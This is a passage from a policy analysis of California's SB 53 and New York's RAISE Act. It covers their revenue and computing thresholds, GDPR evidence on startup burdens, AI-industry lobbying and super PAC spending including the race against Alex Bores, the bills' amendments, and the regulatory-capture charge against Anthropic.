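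It would also be harder to arrange. A company could lower its float for one day by depressing its share price, but revenue builds up over a calendar year. Splitting the business would not help, because the laws add up the revenue of companies under the same control. The most likely response is therefore to delay a few contracts until January.

The computing threshold is easier to avoid. A laboratory planning to train a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut the run by 5% and avoid the duties entirely, probably with little loss of performance. A laboratory earning less than $500 million would save only the cost of the basic duties, while one earning more would also save the cost of the heavier duties. Any later fine-tuning would count toward the threshold.

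### A privacy law with almost no exemption

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to what opponents of the AI bills fear. Since May 2018 it has applied to organisations of every size that handle the personal data of people in the European Union. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from some record-keeping, but not if they handle personal data regularly, as almost any software company does.

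*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compares investment in European and American technology startups before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to American startups, European ones had about 18% fewer deals a week after the law took effect, and their average deal raised about 40% less. These effects are large, but they cover only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

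*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. These counts do not measure what each developer spent on compliance, and some of the apps that disappeared may have had few users or relied on data their users did not want to share. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can know which of the missing ones would have succeeded.

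Both studies are good evidence that a broad law with few exemptions can discourage new companies, but they are poor evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which are much narrower. A student who publishes an app that stores email addresses has duties under the GDPR, but would have to spend tens of millions of dollars on computing before either state law applied.

### Who bears the burden under a $500 million threshold

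The studies support the claim that rules weigh more on small firms, but only for rules that apply equally to firms of all sizes. Rules that exempt small firms tend to weigh most on companies that have just outgrown the exemption.

The RAISE Act as passed imposed the same duties on every company above its threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Opponents could fairly say that a 150-person laboratory would have spent a far larger share of its revenue on compliance than Google.

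The current laws still impose a smaller set of basic duties on every frontier developer. If meeting these duties cost $100,000 a year, the laboratory with $40 million in revenue would spend 0.25% of its revenue on compliance. A company with $30 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.001%, even if its compliance cost twice as much. The laboratory's burden would be heavier relative to its revenue, but still small.

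The heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. If they cost $1.5 million a year, a company that has just reached that threshold would pay 0.3% of its revenue. A company with $30 billion in revenue might pay three times as much, but that would be 0.015% of its revenue. So the fixed-cost argument applies to the current laws, but mainly to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

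Congress gave some newly listed companies a five-year exemption to soften a similar step up in costs, but the California and New York laws have no grace period. Giving a newly covered developer even one year to prepare its first framework would spread the initial cost over a period when its revenue was probably still rising. The largest developers would get no relief.

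## Who paid for the lobbying and what changed in the bills

Starting the heavier duties at $500 million in revenue considerably helps a frontier developer with $300 million, but not a seven-person startup that builds on other companies' models, which has no duties either way. Opponents of the bills talked mostly about such startups, but their funding, their membership and the amendments that followed better indicate which companies stood to benefit.

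### The startup network and its backers

The American Innovators Network is a coalition of early-stage AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. In 2025 the network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms to lobby in Albany and across New York, according to state records that Transformer reviewed. One of the firms, J Strategies, offered "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting local people to support the cause and organising petitions and social media posts.

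The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

Some of this money went toward fighting bills other than the RAISE Act. The network's memo to legislators also opposed the New York Artificial Intelligence Act and a bill on training data, and warned that teachers and domestic violence services could face legal trouble for using AI. Neither group could have been a "large developer" under the RAISE Act. By opposing the three bills together, the network made the possible harms of a broad bill look like reasons to reject the narrower RAISE Act.

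Andreessen Horowitz invests in many startups that only build applications, but it also has stakes in companies that train large models. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that the firm is an investor in OpenAI. It also joined Safe Superintelligence's $1 billion funding round in 2024 and led a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The RAISE Act as passed could have applied in full to labs like these once they had trained a large enough model. The firm therefore did have an interest in defending small companies, though these were well funded despite having few staff and low sales.

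Bores said he had twice sent drafts of the RAISE Act to the leading AI companies before introducing it, and that some had replied in detail. He complained that venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest changes and then paid to defeat the bill. In June 2025 he also claimed that Andreessen Horowitz's representatives were calling New York members of Congress to get them to speak out against it, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

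The trade associations represent much larger companies. Amazon, Google and Meta have belonged to both CCIA and NetChoice, another technology association, and Apple has belonged to CCIA. Both associations and the Business Software Alliance signed the May 2025 letter to New York's legislative leaders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). The letter's warning about barriers to entry for new model developers therefore came partly from associations of the companies those developers would compete with. The warning could still be correct, but it is weak evidence of what new developers wanted.

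### Campaign money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Leading the Future supports light federal regulation that overrides state AI laws, while its main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards.

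| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million to a linked non-profit |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
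| Spending on Bores's race | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The sums in Bores's race come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, which also gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs. That total covers only House and Senate races, so it excludes spending such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

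Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It had just over $20 million left after the November 2026 elections, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its donors include the Andreessen Horowitz founders, the Brockmans and the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Greg Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected.

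These sums are large compared with the cost of complying with the frontier laws. If 15 frontier developers each spent $1.5 million a year on the heavier duties, the total would be $22.5 million a year. Both the number of developers and the cost for each are high guesses, but Leading the Future's $54 million would still cover everyone's compliance for more than two years. Its donors are unlikely to have spent that much to avoid the paperwork in SB 53. They had more reason to worry about stricter laws that might come later, and to want a federal law that displaced state rules on all kinds of AI.

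Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the government regulates AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that nobody spend the money on elections, and that Dario Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million. Even with that condition, a group that receives $20 million for other work can spend more of its unrestricted money on candidates.

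Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides at over $180 million. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, compares their approach to the cryptocurrency industry's. In 2024 Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, which showed other politicians what might happen to them if they opposed the industry.

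### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future tried something similar with Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. In its first advertisement, in early December 2025, it said the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". In later advertisements, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. These attacks had nothing to do with the costs of a safety law for small companies.

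Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39%. Leading the Future's money may have mattered in a race that close, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several other reasons for the result. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Some observers thought the attacks made Bores better known.

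The winner, Lasher, was not an obvious ally for the industry. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race.

The two networks then spent much less on contested races. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so the victories of 41 candidates it backed are weak evidence of its influence. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost. Scott Wiener, whose SB 53 Leading the Future wants Congress to override, won a House seat with Public First's help.

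### What legislators changed in SB 53

Leading the Future spent its money on elections and had existed for only a few weeks when legislators finished amending SB 53, so its spending probably had little effect on the bill. The trade groups had been writing to the committees for months by then. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is stronger evidence that lobbying was the cause than the order of events alone.

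The September text dropped the yearly outside audits, which the committee had delayed until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. This change did not help the 150-person laboratory with $40 million in sales, because the July version covered only companies with more than $100 million in revenue.

Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempted companies between the two figures from having to write a framework and from the act's civil penalty.

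The smallest frontier developers ended up slightly worse off. In the July version, every duty fell on a "large developer", and the committee's amendment limited that term to companies above $100 million, so the 150-person laboratory would have had no duties. The September text created the lower tier, which gave the laboratory basic duties. These duties are light, but an amendment meant only to help the smallest companies would not have added them.

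According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July text would have limited the Attorney General's rulemaking to new definitions that covered "well-resourced large developers" at the frontier. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors might well have counted as well-resourced despite its low sales. Any change now needs new legislation, which protects such a laboratory from a sudden redefinition. OpenAI and Google gained little, since any sensible definition would have covered them.

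**Critical safety incidents.** The signed law has narrower rules on stolen weights and loss of control, as described earlier. It also counts a model's deception as a critical safety incident only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, a condition missing from the July version. These changes reduce what every frontier developer must report, regardless of revenue.

Some less noticed changes helped only the largest companies. The July text would have required a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. It would also have required the developer to disclose how long outside evaluators had spent with the model and what limits it had placed on their work. The signed law requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

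Not every change favoured the industry. The July version defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the signed law lowered the threshold to more than 50. Legislators also granted none of four requests from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, which wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, enforcement limited to material failures, an assurance that developers would not be responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, and removal of the separate whistleblower rules.

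The committee's statement is good evidence that opposition shaped the bill, though it does not link specific changes to specific letters. Wiener also had another reason to compromise, since Newsom had vetoed his previous bill and could veto this one too.

### A complaint that SB 53 exempted small companies

In the same letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 left out small developers whose models might be just as dangerous, and said the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size." This objection is hard to reconcile with the usual argument that fines threaten small companies. The groups quoted Newsom's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size and had named DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a small developer with an influential model.

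The letter overstated the exemption, because the basic duties apply to frontier developers of any revenue. DeepSeek was also a poor example, because removing the revenue test would not have brought its V3 model under the law. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply these two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of SB 53's computing threshold.

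CCIA had signed the New York coalition's letter warning about barriers to entry only four months earlier. The two letters are partly consistent, because a group might want any duties to be light and to depend on how dangerous the model is, so that a small company with a dangerous model would have the same modest duties as Google. The position was not new, since CalChamber's coalition had also said in 2024 that small models can be risky.

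But if legislators had done what the September letter asked, the 150-person laboratory could have had all the duties of a large frontier developer, including the framework. Venture investors warned about this outcome. It would have suited CCIA's large member companies much better, because their smaller competitors would have lost their lighter rules.

The letter also quoted another reason the working group gave for caution, which was that a test based on a company's total revenue can catch a large established business in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. CalChamber represents many such businesses, but one would be covered only if it also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

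### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

Governor Hochul wanted to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's wording, almost unchanged, according to two people who had seen her proposed changes and described them to the journalist Issie Lapowsky in early December 2025. Lapowsky reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

The proposal already contained the main changes that became law in March 2026, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the removal of the ban on risky releases.

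One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that Leading the Future had "scared" Governor Hochul, since its first advertisement against Bores appeared the same week, many months before his primary. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said campaign donations had no effect on government decisions and that Hochul judged bills on their merits. Bores, on the other side, had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

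Hochul also had a policy reason. When she signed the act, she said it built on California's framework and gave the two states a common standard while the federal government failed to act. At the time, President Trump was promising an executive order against differing state AI rules, and a New York law that matched California's would be easier to defend against the complaint that rules varied from state to state.

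Tech:NYC, the local technology industry's lobbying group, had not asked for so much. Lapowsky's sources said it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. This counts against the idea that Hochul simply adopted the industry's requests, although other groups wanted her to veto the act.

The legislature restored part of what the proposal removed. The final text kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, and added a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

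The table shows who gained from the main changes in each state. For the other changes, it assumes the $500 million threshold is already in place, because removing a duty doesn't help a company that the threshold already exempts from it.

| Change | Frontier developers with $500 million or less | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | Relief for those above $100 million | None |
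| SB 53: basic duties for companies below the threshold | New duties for those at or below $100 million | None |
| SB 53: audits dropped | None | Relief |
| SB 53: Attorney General's rulemaking removed | Protection from a wider definition | Little |
| SB 53: incident definitions narrowed | Relief | Relief |
| SB 53: assessments of internal risks kept from the public | None | Relief |
| RAISE Act: computing cost replaced by revenue | Relief from the heavier duties | None |
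| RAISE Act: ban on risky releases dropped | None | Relief |
| RAISE Act: rules on distilled models dropped | Some | Relief |
| RAISE Act: incident definitions narrowed | Relief | Relief |

Distillation is in both columns because large developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Under the act as passed, a distilled version that cost more than $5 million in computing would have needed the same safety documents as the original.

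Protecting small companies can justify California's higher threshold and New York's revenue test, but not dropping audits or the ban on risky releases once small companies were exempt from both. The companies that gained from those two changes have more than $500 million in revenue. There were other arguments for the changes, such as the lack of agreed auditing standards and the vagueness of "unreasonable risk".

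### The regulatory-capture charge against Anthropic

Supporters of the bills have had to answer accusations of regulatory capture, which is when an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps out new competitors.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of spreading fear to capture regulators. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark about the dangers of AI. He also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

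Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of startups, so harming them would make no commercial sense. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic had told the California legislature in a letter that smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens".

The text of SB 53 mostly supports Amodei. A company that wanted to burden new competitors would have asked for the bill to cover small developers as well, as CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet did. Clark had also criticised the RAISE Act for endangering smaller companies, which would be odd if Anthropic had hoped to use the act against them.

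A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so complying with SB 53 took less work for Anthropic than for a large rival that did not. A company that markets itself as careful also gains when the law makes its competitors' safety practices easier to compare with its own. But the competitors that lose from this are other large developers, not the startups Sacks was worried about.

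Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily, and less that it would lead to rules that shut out rivals. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a main channel, and 13 named direct advocacy. These are informed opinions, not measurements of what lobbying achieved. The attention paid to seven-person startups in a debate about frontier developers is a plausible example of agenda-setting.

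*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, but a strong advantage for whoever was defending existing policy. That advantage helped opponents of the state bills, who needed only one governor to refuse to sign. It now affects both sides in Congress. After the November elections, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The law his group wants, which would preempt state rules, also needs 60 votes.
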